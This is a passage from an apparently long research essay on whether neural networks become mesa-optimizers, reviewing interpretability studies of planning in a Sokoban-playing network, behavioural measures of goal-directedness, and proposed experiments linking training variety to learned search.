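As the experiments on rhyme showed, a probe can find information that a network doesn't use. Bush and colleagues therefore built levels with a short route and a long one, where the network would normally take the short one. In half the levels the player had to walk one of the routes, and in the other half it had to push a box along one. The team altered the network's activity so that it represented the squares on the short route as never used, and the first square of the long route as the way to go.

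When they altered the third module, the network took the long route in 98.8% of the walking levels and 80.6% of the pushing levels. Random changes of similar size produced the long route in 27.8% and 4.1%. The team had marked only the first square of the long route, but the arrows changed to form a complete new plan along it, which would not have happened if the alteration had affected only the next move.

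The team had designed these simple levels for the purpose. Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test, trying to change single moves on ordinary difficult levels. Altering the activity that their box probe read changed the push as intended in 49.3% of cases. Changes that would leave a box stuck tended to fail, so they also tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without an obvious dead end. By this looser measure, they succeeded in 82.5% of cases.

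They had much less success with a probe for the network's next target. Changing what the probe read altered the network's behaviour as intended in only 13.2% of cases, even on the generous count. The network clearly uses its representation of where boxes will go, but it is less clear whether it also represents a goal that researchers could replace with another.

### How the network builds a plan

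Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then looked for the mechanism that produces the plan. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, they examined all 96 channels of the same 1.29-million-parameter network. A channel is a grid of numbers, one for each square of the board. They found that 59 of the channels represent parts of paths. In one, for example, a high number on a square means that a box there will go right.

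The network builds its paths as follows:

1. Filters that respond to boxes, targets and the player mark the first few squares of possible paths.
2. Other filters extend the paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They extend a path more strongly in a straight line than around a corner, so paths tend to turn only when they can't go straight on.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The same filters spread these back along any path that has run into an obstacle, which weakens it and lets another path take over.
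4. If paths lead in different directions from the same square, they suppress each other until only the strongest remains. The team calls this a winner-takes-all mechanism.

Erasing what the path channels had carried over from earlier moves lowered the share of levels that the network solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by only 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the path channels matter more even when the number erased is the same.

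Changing the path channels directly also worked better than using the earlier probes. The table shows how often each method changed the network's action as intended.

| What the researchers altered | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels for box movements | 86.3% |
| Channels for player movements | 53.2% |
| Both kinds of channel | 88.1% |
| Activity read by the earlier box probe | 82.5% |
| Activity read by the earlier player probe | 20.7% |

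The channels for player movements score lower partly because they affect the action only when the player isn't pushing a box, and the team did not exclude cases where the player is pushing one.

They also tested the third step, which resembles backtracking in ordinary search programs. In one level, a path growing backwards from the target went up a passage and hit a wall. Negative numbers spread back from the wall, and the path took a different route. When the researchers made those numbers positive, the network kept the bad path and extended it through the wall. Across 512 levels, a similar change kept paths from weakening in 85.1% of cases in the channels for distant moves and 48.9% of cases in the channels for near-future moves.

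An explanation of a network is more convincing if it lets researchers repair a failure. The original network fails on some very large levels because its path signals fade with distance. The team strengthened the relevant weights by 20%, and the network could then solve a level on a 40-by-40 grid, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 grids. They found the same main mechanisms in four more networks trained from different random starting points.

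This success may be hard to repeat in other kinds of networks. The DRC design has separate activations for each square, so a plan can appear in the network as a map of the board. A language model has no such map to help researchers find its plans.

### Does the network search?

Taufeeque's team interprets its findings differently in its two papers. The 2024 paper defines a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. By these definitions, the team concluded with low confidence that the network has plans but does not search. It had found no clear sign of several plans at once, and a probe trained to read the value of a plan had failed.

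The 2025 paper examines the same network and calls it a mesa-optimizer. It says this answers "in the affirmative" the question of whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist, meaning ones that act to achieve a goal.

The network represents competing options and selects between them, which removes one reason for the earlier doubt. In a level where a box could go down and then right, or right and then down, both paths appeared in the network at once. Within about two steps, one had suppressed the other. Cutting the connections between the channels for the two directions left both paths active.

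It is less clear that the network chooses by value. The 2025 paper argues that the numbers in the path channels work somewhat like a value function, which estimates how much reward an action will lead to. Targets produce positive numbers, obstacles produce negative ones, and the network picks the option with the higher number. But the network loses 0.1 points for each step in training, so a longer path should have a lower value, and the path channels do not reflect this.

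The network usually takes the shorter path because paths grow at a limited speed and the shorter one tends to connect first. To separate speed from length, the team started the network with two unfinished paths in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. The network chose the longer path when each had two squares left to fill in, but chose the shorter path when the longer one had three left and the shorter one had two.

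This result doesn't rule out search. Breadth-first search, a standard search algorithm, explores every route at the same pace and stops when one reaches the goal. It finds the shortest route without comparing lengths, since it only checks whether each route has reached the goal.

Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer requires both search and an objective "explicitly represented within the system". At least when it finds a path for a box, the Sokoban network searches through possibilities and selects among them by a rule that favours paths that connect early and strongly. It is less clear whether the network compares complete solutions, because the 2025 paper can't explain how it determines when to switch from one box to another.

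The case for calling the network a mesa-optimizer is weakest on whether it represents an objective. The researchers found no separate part that takes a plan and determines how good it is. The network's tendency to find short paths comes only from the timing of the process, much as a bottle cap's function comes only from its shape. One could still say that the network represents the objective of getting boxes to targets, because it represents where the targets are and its paths grow from them.

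The 2025 paper makes a good case that the network searches, but whether it is a mesa-optimizer depends on the definition. It is one if the definition allows an objective to be spread across the parts of the network that build the plan. If the objective must be something researchers could identify and replace, nobody has yet shown that the network has one.

The experiment with the two paths also shows how behaviour can mislead people about an objective. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the mesa-objective from the behavioural objective, which an ideal observer would infer from what a system does. Someone who watched the network solve ordinary levels might infer that it counts steps and tries to keep the number low, and only an artificial starting point showed otherwise.

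### Chess moves and straight lines

In 2024 Erik Jenner and others reported evidence of learned look-ahead in the neural network of Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays better than any human. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as look-ahead over a few moves, and Bush and colleagues point out that the study did not investigate whether the network can plan more generally. A network could represent the likely reply to one promising move without comparing that move with others. In chess programs, a search program outside the network usually makes those comparisons.

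A very different candidate is a transformer that fits a line to data. Suppose it reads the pairs (1, 3), (2, 5) and (3, 7) and has to complete a pair that starts with 4. The pairs lie on a straight line, so the answer is 9. If the numbers are noisy, the usual solution is to find the line with the smallest total squared error. Johannes von Oswald and others argued in 2023 that transformers do this kind of fitting internally while their parameters stay fixed. That would make them mesa-optimizers whose objective is to reduce the error.

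If von Oswald and others are right, such a transformer optimizes without planning. It chooses among lines, not actions, and represents nothing about the future, so Taufeeque and colleagues don't count it as agentic. Its answers alone couldn't show that it optimizes, because a formula can give the best line directly, without any search. Researchers would have to show that the network starts with a poor line and improves it step by step.

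### Measuring goals from behaviour

Analysing a network's internals is slow, and the Sokoban network has taken several papers. It would be much easier to measure from behaviour how strongly a system pursues a goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to do this called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing a goal to something when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

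They illustrate it with a mouse in the middle of a corridor. A piece of cheese lies to the left or the right, with equal probability, and the mouse moves towards it 80% of the time. To find out how well the goal of getting cheese predicts this, one first constructs a range of imaginary mice that pursue cheese with different degrees of competence. Apart from that, each imaginary mouse behaves as randomly as possible, which is where "maximum entropy" comes from. One then picks the imaginary mouse that best predicts the real one and checks how much it improves on guessing:

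MEG = average log-probability of the real choices under the best goal-based prediction − the same average under random guessing

The best imaginary mouse here also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Its average log-probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5, or −0.69. The real mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

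The measure sensibly gives a score of 0 for cheese to a mouse that always turns left, because such a mouse, though completely predictable, would move away from the cheese as often as towards it. A system also scores 0 for any goal that it can't affect. More surprisingly, a mouse that always ran away from the cheese would score 0.69, because the measure treats avoiding something as just as goal-directed as seeking it.

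MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG on a small grid where the player has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. The score fell as they made the player's moves more random. It also fell as they enlarged the goal area, because more ways of behaving then succeeded, so success was weaker evidence of pursuing the goal.

However, MEG can't identify a mesa-optimizer, because it doesn't measure how a system chooses. A list of the best move for every position would get the same score as a planner that made the same moves. Lind's associative learning program would also score well, although it never looks ahead. MEG's imaginary mice choose actions by nearly the same rule as the program, except that the mice use expected reward where the program uses learned value.

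The score also depends on which goals the researcher thinks to test. If any goal is allowed, every system that behaves predictably fits the goal of doing exactly what it does. A system with an unusual goal may score low only because nobody has tested for that goal. MEG also measures behaviour in a particular set of situations, so two almost identical systems can get very different scores if one early difference leads them into different parts of their environment. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge these problems and say that understanding a network's internal algorithm could avoid some of them.

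### Can anyone measure a goal objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that either approach can work. They argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any measure shows only how well a system fits the model a researcher has chosen for it.

Much of their argument concerns how precisely to describe a goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. It might want the cheese now or not mind waiting. All these descriptions predict the same behaviour in the corridor, and a researcher can always add more detail. They also point out that the calculations become unmanageable when two mice react to each other, since each mouse's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

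Different goals can produce the same behaviour, but experiments can help tell them apart. In Hubinger and colleagues' maze example, a network that looks for doors and one that looks for red things behave alike until someone paints the doors blue. Researchers can't rule out every possible description of a network's goal, but they can test the ones that matter. If two descriptions would lead to the same behaviour in every situation, someone worried about the network's behaviour probably doesn't need to choose between them.

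Rajcic and Søgaard object to internal measures because very different mechanisms can pursue the same goal. To show this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is a good reason to doubt that a single detector could find goals in all networks. The result is less relevant to the Sokoban experiments, in which researchers studied a network's activity while it played and checked their interpretation by changing that activity.

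Their evidence from biology is a bigger problem for the search for a represented objective. They cite a 2024 study by Mohamady El-Gaby and others, which found that mice track their progress through a task. Rajcic and Søgaard take this to mean that a mouse can head for a goal without representing the goal itself. The Sokoban network's preference for short paths is similar, because it affects behaviour without being represented anywhere in the network. A network could reliably pursue something dangerous in the same way without being a mesa-optimizer in the strict sense.

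Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness may be useful, but they would prefer to observe how systems behave in realistic simulations, without assuming that the systems have internal goals. Simulations can reveal harmful behaviour but, like the tool tests on ravens, may not show whether the behaviour comes from planning or habit.

### Four grades of evidence

A single yes-or-no test for mesa-optimization would hide how much these cases differ. It is more useful to grade the evidence by what researchers have shown inside the network:

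1. **A causal plan:** The network represents later actions or their results, and changing that representation changes what it does.
2. **Competing options:** The network represents at least two alternatives for the same choice, and researchers can show how one of them wins.
3. **A represented objective:** Some identifiable part of the network determines which options count as good.
4. **A replaceable objective:** When researchers change that part, the network makes competent plans for the new objective.

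The first two grades are evidence of planning and choice. The last two would distinguish a mesa-optimizer from a network that has learned a good procedure for one kind of problem. The table applies the grades to the networks discussed so far.

| Network | Causal plan | Competing options | Represented objective | Replaceable objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) in Sokoban | Yes | Yes | Partly | Not shown |
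| Leela Chess Zero's network | A few moves ahead | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Transformers that fit lines | Does not apply | Not shown | Possibly | Not shown |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku writing couplets | Yes | Partly | Not shown | Not shown |
| Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters choosing "an" | One word ahead | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |

Claude gets "partly" for competing options because features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it wrote the line, but the experiment did not show how it chose between them. The first grade does not apply to the transformers that fit lines, because they have no plan to test. The best evidence of search in the table comes from the smallest network whose size is known, which has about one ten-thousandth as many parameters as the Qwen3 model. This is partly because the internal workings of small networks are easier to study.

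When researchers replace the rhyme that a Qwen3 model has stored, the model often writes the new rhyme instead. This result comes close to the fourth grade in one respect. But a rhyme constrains only one word, and nobody has shown that the model uses it to compare different ways of writing the line.

For the Sokoban network, a useful check would be to add the signal for a target to an empty square and see whether the network pushes a box there. But this would change the network's representation of the board, not its goal, in the same way that a misprinted address can send a person to the wrong place without changing her goal.

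Researchers could change the objective by making the filters that start paths at targets respond to another feature of the board instead, such as a floor tile of a new colour. They would probably also have to change the signals that stop a path at a target. If the network then pushed boxes to the coloured tiles by sensible routes, avoiding walls and abandoning dead ends as before, researchers would have replaced its objective without breaking its planning procedure. If it no longer planned well, the objective would probably be too entangled with the rest of the procedure to replace in this way, and the case for calling the network a mesa-optimizer would be weaker.

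## How could a link between training conditions and planning be tested?

Researchers who can measure planning inside a network can test directly whether certain training conditions produce more of it. The inference from animals is less direct because it combines a correlation between a selection pressure and brain size with one between brain size and planning. Even if biologists had firmly established both correlations, they could infer almost nothing from them about whether the pressure is linked to planning.

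### Why two correlations are not enough

Suppose that, across many species, the difficulty of finding food correlates 0.6 with brain size, and brain size correlates 0.5 with planning ability. The second figure is generous, because even the correlation between birds' relative brain size and their technical innovations is only about 0.37. Given these two figures, the correlation between the difficulty of finding food and planning ability could be anywhere from about −0.39 to 0.99, so their product, 0.3, is not a reliable estimate of it.

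To derive this range, put all three quantities on scales with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The pressure and planning then each consist of a part that brain size predicts and a remainder unrelated to brain size:

- pressure = 0.6 × size + 0.8 × *u*
- planning = 0.5 × size + 0.87 × *v*

The remainders, *u* and *v*, also have a standard deviation of 1. Their multipliers follow from the correlations, because the squares in each line have to add up to 1 (0.6² + 0.8² = 1, for example). The pressure and planning can be correlated because both go with size, or because their remainders go together:

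correlation of pressure with planning = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.87 × (correlation of *u* with *v*)

The first part is 0.30, and the multiplier in the second is 0.69. The two known correlations don't restrict the correlation between *u* and *v*, which can be anything from −1 to 1. The total can therefore range from 0.30 − 0.69 to 0.30 + 0.69.

Brain size accounts for only 36% of the variation in the pressure and 25% of the variation in planning, and the remaining variation in the two could be related in any way. Among species with equally large brains, those with the scarcest food might use their neurons to remember places and plan less than the others. The pressure could then be correlated with larger brains but less planning. The estimate of 0.3 is right only if the pressure is unrelated to planning among species with brains of the same size, and checking that requires measuring planning.

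Even if the pressure correlates positively with brain size, and brain size with planning, the pressure is guaranteed to correlate positively with planning only if the squares of those two correlations add up to more than 1. If brain size correlated 0.37 with planning, the pressure would have to correlate above 0.93 with brain size. Parameter count would be an even worse intermediate step, because engineers choose it.

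### A prediction to test

The toy model in Hubinger and colleagues' paper makes a prediction about training and search that doesn't involve size. It treats training as a limited supply of "optimization power", measured in bits, where each bit halves the range of behaviours still under consideration. Training can spend this supply on ready responses or on a network that does its own searching. The model assumes that it chooses *x* to maximise:

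(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

- *P* is the total optimization power of training, roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
- *N* is the number of different situations in training, each of which needs its own behaviour.
- *x* is the optimization power that the trained network applies in each situation when it runs.
- *f*(*x*) is what training has to spend to produce a network that can search this much.

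The ability to search uses *f*(*x*) of *P*, which leaves *P* − *f*(*x*) to be split among ready responses for *N* situations. All of *x* is available in every situation, because the network can run a new search in each one.

Hubinger and colleagues don't specify *f*(*x*), so this example uses *f*(*x*) = *x*² and *P* = 100. Raising *x* slightly adds the same amount of search in every situation, but takes 2*x*/*N* times that amount away from the ready responses. The best *x* is *N*/2, where the gain equals the loss. Training can't use more than 100 bits, so *x* can't exceed 10, which it reaches at *N* = 20.

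| Situations (*N*) | Best *x* | Bits of ready response per situation | Total per situation | Total without any search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

Search makes almost no difference with two situations, but with a hundred, a network that searches has ten times as much optimization power in each situation as one that doesn't.

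The shape of this increase depends on the made-up function *f*(*x*). If *f*(*x*) were 10*x*, the best *x* would be 0 below 10 situations and would jump to 10 above that. But whatever *f*(*x*) is, a larger *N* never makes less search the better choice. An experiment should therefore test whether search increases with the variety of training, without expecting a particular curve.

The model also predicts that longer training will lead to more search only if the training is varied enough. With ten situations, raising *P* from 100 to 400 leaves *x* at 5, and all the extra power goes into ready responses. With a hundred situations, the same increase raises *x* from 10 to 20.

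Hubinger and colleagues call many of the model's assumptions "questionable". The model assumes that nothing learned in one situation helps in another, which is false of most games. Such transfer also makes *N* hard to count, since two mazes may differ in every turn and still have the same general layout. The model further assumes that the effort of building a searcher doesn't depend on *N*, that a bit of search is worth as much as a bit of ready response, and that the network has enough computation at run time to carry out the search. It also assumes that training finds the best *x*, although gradient descent may never reach it. Even if all these assumptions held, *x* would measure search of any kind, which need not be planning.

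### Experiments with more and less varied training

Guez and colleagues came close to testing the prediction with Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle. They trained two DRC networks on 1,000, 10,000 or 900,000 levels, then compared their success on those levels and on new ones. After training on 10,000 levels, DRC(3,3) did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels, while DRC(1,1) did 33.5 points worse. The gaps were larger with fewer training levels, especially for DRC(1,1). The results were similar in Boxworld, a game where the player must collect keys and open boxes in the right order.

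A small gap suggests that a network has learned something more general than the answers to its training levels. But Guez and colleagues measured only performance, and a network could also do well on new levels by using good rules of thumb. The comparison between the two networks is also hard to interpret because they differ in both parameters and computation.

Reducing the number of levels also changed more than their variety. Networks trained on only 1,000 levels solved a smaller share of their training levels than networks trained on larger sets did. Guez and colleagues think a larger set lets a network progress naturally from easy levels to hard ones. Some of the networks trained with little variety may therefore have done badly because they made little progress early in training, regardless of the pressure to search.

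Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, controlled the variety of training tasks more precisely. They trained transformers on a harder version of the line-fitting problem, with eight inputs instead of one. Each task was a hidden set of eight weights that determined the output, apart from some random noise. The network read up to 16 examples and predicted each output from the examples before it. An ideal memoriser would compare the examples with every task from training and rely on those that fitted best. The general solution, ridge regression, works for any weights.

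With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers performed like the memoriser, and with more tasks they moved towards ridge regression. Below a threshold of between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, further training on more examples of each task eventually made the transformers less like ridge regression. Above the threshold, it made them more like ridge regression, even though memorising would have given a better training score. This roughly fits the toy model's prediction about longer training.

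The threshold also depended on the network. A smaller transformer stopped memorising somewhere between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and making it wider or deeper raised its threshold. Widening the larger transformer had no effect. Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, lowered the threshold. A bigger network can therefore need more varied training before it stops memorising. An experimenter who increased only the parameter count might find that behaviour became less general, became more general or didn't change, depending on the number of training tasks.

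Raventós and colleagues identified the network's method by comparing its predictions with those of the two ideal solutions. This comparison doesn't show how the network computes its predictions. Ridge regression has a formula, so a network can use it without searching, and the task involves no actions or future consequences. The experiment shows that a network can move from stored answers to a general procedure. Flexible planning may require that change, but it also requires much more.

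Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, also studied the mechanism. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of ten symbols generated by Markov chains, in which the probability of each next symbol depends only on the current one. A network can predict the next symbol by memorising the training chains and identifying which one produced the sequence. It can also count how often each symbol has followed the current one earlier in the sequence, a method that works for any chain.

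Gibson and colleagues found a separate circuit for each method by disabling the network's internal connections one at a time. The memorising circuit condenses the sequence into a summary that identifies the chain. When they replaced this summary with one from a different chain, the network's predictions suited that chain. A test of planning needs this kind of causal evidence, although predicting the next symbol is not planning.

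Networks trained on fewer than about 94 chains memorised them. Networks trained on more chains learned to count, but those with fewer than an estimated 7,000 went back to memorising after enough further training. Two studies of the same network could therefore get different results because one team stopped training earlier.

The lower threshold depended on how fast each circuit developed. When Gibson and colleagues slowed learning in the counting circuit without changing the network's design, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorisation by giving the network the identity of the chain it was reading, the threshold rose about tenfold. They infer that the circuits compete during training and that whichever develops faster early on holds the other back. This conflicts with the toy model's assumption that training always finds the best balance between ready responses and search.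 Planning could be held back in the same way if simple habits improve a network's score before a search procedure is complete enough to help.

Other recent papers report a similar effect of variety but reveal less about mechanisms. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) uses the networks' predictions to show the same shift from memorising to generalising in several kinds of task. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) uses errors on training and test data, and reports that the test error rises as training continues if there are few tasks but keeps falling if there are many. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) also takes some measurements from the trained attention weights, but uses them to check a mathematical theory of learning.

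Only the Sokoban researchers have looked for plans inside networks in this way, and they have not varied the training levels. Bush and colleagues examined copies of their network saved every million moves during the first 50 million moves of training. As the network's internal plans became more accurate, it also benefited more from extra time before its first move. This shows when planning developed in one training run, but not which features of the training produced it.

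### Varying one thing at a time

A direct test would vary the training conditions and measure how well the resulting networks plan. Comparing existing networks would not be enough, because they differ in too many ways. For example, Bush and colleagues trained theirs for 250 million moves with a penalty of 0.01 points per move, while Taufeeque and colleagues used two billion moves and a penalty of 0.1.

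Sokoban would be a sensible place to start, because methods for finding and changing a network's plans in the game already exist. Researchers could train many DRC networks on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 or 900,000 levels from the same generator. They would then change each network's plan on new levels and count how often its behaviour changed as intended. Each network could first be trained on some easy levels, so that fewer fail to start learning.

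Parameters, serial computation and training computation could all affect the result. The DRC design lets a test separate their effects fairly well. The first number in each name is the number of modules, and the second is the number of times they run per move.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| The same design with different numbers of levels | Parameters, serial computation and training computation | Variety of training |
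| DRC(1,1) and DRC(1,9) | Parameters | Serial computation |
| DRC(1,9) and DRC(9,1) | Module runs per move | Parameters |

The first comparison tests the toy model. Repeating it in each design would show whether the effect of variety depends on size, as Raventós and colleagues found.

Training computation is harder to hold fixed between designs. DRC(3,3) uses about three times as much computation per move as DRC(1,1), so if both used the same total, DRC(3,3) would get only about a third as much practice. The study would have to compare them once with equal numbers of moves and once with equal computation.

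Even within one design, a network trained on more levels repeats each level less often. A level lasts at most about 120 moves, so over two billion moves a network would play each of 900,000 levels at least 18 times, but each of 1,000 levels more than 16,000 times. To separate the effects of variety and repetition, researchers should vary the length of training at each number of levels. This would also test the toy model's prediction about longer training.

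### Scoring the plans

The score should come from causal interventions rather than probes. At a minimum, it should measure the first grade of evidence for a mesa-optimizer, a plan that affects behaviour. It also has to allow for random disruption, since a network may change its route simply because someone has disturbed it. A simple correction is:

score = (success with the intended change − success with a random change) ÷ (100% − success with a random change)

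Bush and colleagues tried to make their network push a box along a longer route. Changing the third module worked in 80.6% of cases, compared with 4.1% for random changes. Changing the first module worked in 56.2% of cases, compared with 31.5% for random changes. Correcting for the random changes gives scores of 80% for the third module and 36% for the first, so the first module looks much less important than its raw score suggests.

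A weak player could also score low because it can't finish the new route, even if it has a plan. Researchers could compare networks at points in training when they solve equally many new levels, and use only test levels that all of them can solve unaided. But planning probably helps a network solve levels, so matching networks by success may hide part of the effect, much as correcting for body size may hide part of what a large brain is for. Reporting the results both with and without matching would be better.

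If greater variety raised the planning score in networks that were equally good at the game, that would be good evidence for the toy model's prediction. If success on new levels improved but the score stayed the same, variety probably led to better rules of thumb. If the score fell, that would count against the model, at least in Sokoban.

### Random seeds and related networks

Networks with the same design and training data can turn out differently because they start with different random parameters, which engineers set with a number called a seed. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks from different seeds on 94 chains, right at the threshold. Some learned to count early, while others still had not learned after 50,000 training steps. Averaging the networks would have been misleading, because the result would have looked like a half-finished counting circuit, which hardly any of them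 had.

An experiment with only a few seeds can easily miss such a split. If each network had an even chance of learning to plan, five networks would all turn out the same way in one experiment out of 16, on average. Guez and colleagues averaged most of their results over five runs. The agreement between Taufeeque and colleagues' five networks suggests that training with 900,000 levels gives consistent results, but outcomes could vary much more with 10,000. A study should train a few networks in every condition, then add many more where the results begin to diverge. Each network should have its own random set of levels, because an odd feature of a small shared set could affect every network trained on it.

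Starting from different seeds also makes the networks more independent than most language models are. Many language models are modified versions of a few base models, so they may have inherited their planning circuits and, like related species, are not independent data points. If *n* related models have planning scores that correlate with one another by *r*, the number of independent models that would give an equally precise average is:

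*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Twenty versions of one base model with a correlation of 0.8 provide about as much information as 1.2 independent models. Someone who treated them as twenty independent models could easily mistake a peculiarity of the base model for an effect of training.

It isn't always obvious which models are related. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) discusses subliminal learning, in which a language model picks up another model's behavioural traits from training data unrelated in meaning to those traits. Two models could therefore be related through their data even if neither is a modified version of the other.

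Researchers could also make use of shared ancestry by copying one base model, training the copies under different conditions and comparing how well they plan, as biologists compare littermates raised on different diets. Any difference beyond random variation would come from the later training. They would still have to repeat this with several unrelated base models, because the same training might improve planning in one and have no effect in another.

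### Measuring planning in other designs

Comparing scores between designs is riskier, because the same measurement can work better in one than in another. Bush and colleagues tried their method on DRC(1,9), DRC(9,1) and a 24-block ResNet, and found evidence of plans in all three, but they had to make their interventions four times as strong for the last two. DRC(9,1) represented box movements clearly only in its sixth to eighth modules, and its plan was easier to read in the eighth module but easier to change in the sixth. In the ResNet, interventions worked very well in the first block, although probes were more accurate in later ones.

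A researcher who used the settings from DRC(3,3) on all these networks might wrongly conclude that some of them hardly plan. But trying every layer and strength and keeping the best result would inflate the scores, especially for networks with more layers. Researchers could choose the settings for each design on a few spare networks, then apply them unchanged to the rest.

Some measures don't transfer between network designs. The ResNet keeps no memory between moves, so waiting can't help it, however well it plans within a move. Bush and colleagues' probes rely on the network's map of the board, which not every design has. The researchers also found signs of planning in a maze game, but that game takes place on a grid too.

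Networks whose methods are already known would help calibrate the tests. Hubinger and colleagues describe TreeQN, a network with a built-in tree search, as an optimizer by design, so a good test should give it a high score. A network that stores an answer for each position should score close to zero. If the two networks get similar scores, the test's results for similar networks mean little.

Automation could make a large study practical. Once researchers know where a design stores its plans, a program can run the same interventions on hundreds of networks. Finding the plans in a new design takes more judgement. Du and Chung gave teams of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether it plans. The agents had no access to Bush and colleagues' paper, but on average they rediscovered 75.8% of its 11 main findings. They were better at using probes than at changing the network's behaviour,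 and the large study would depend most on changing behaviour. Newer models are better than the ones Du and Chung used, so this may already be less of an obstacle.

Until researchers have calibrated the tests, the safest approach is to measure the effect of training variety within each network design and compare only the direction of that effect between designs. If a DRC network scored 80% and a ResNet scored 40%, the gap might only mean that the DRC network's plans are easier to change. But if scores rose with variety in both designs, a difference in how well the test works on each could not easily explain the rise.
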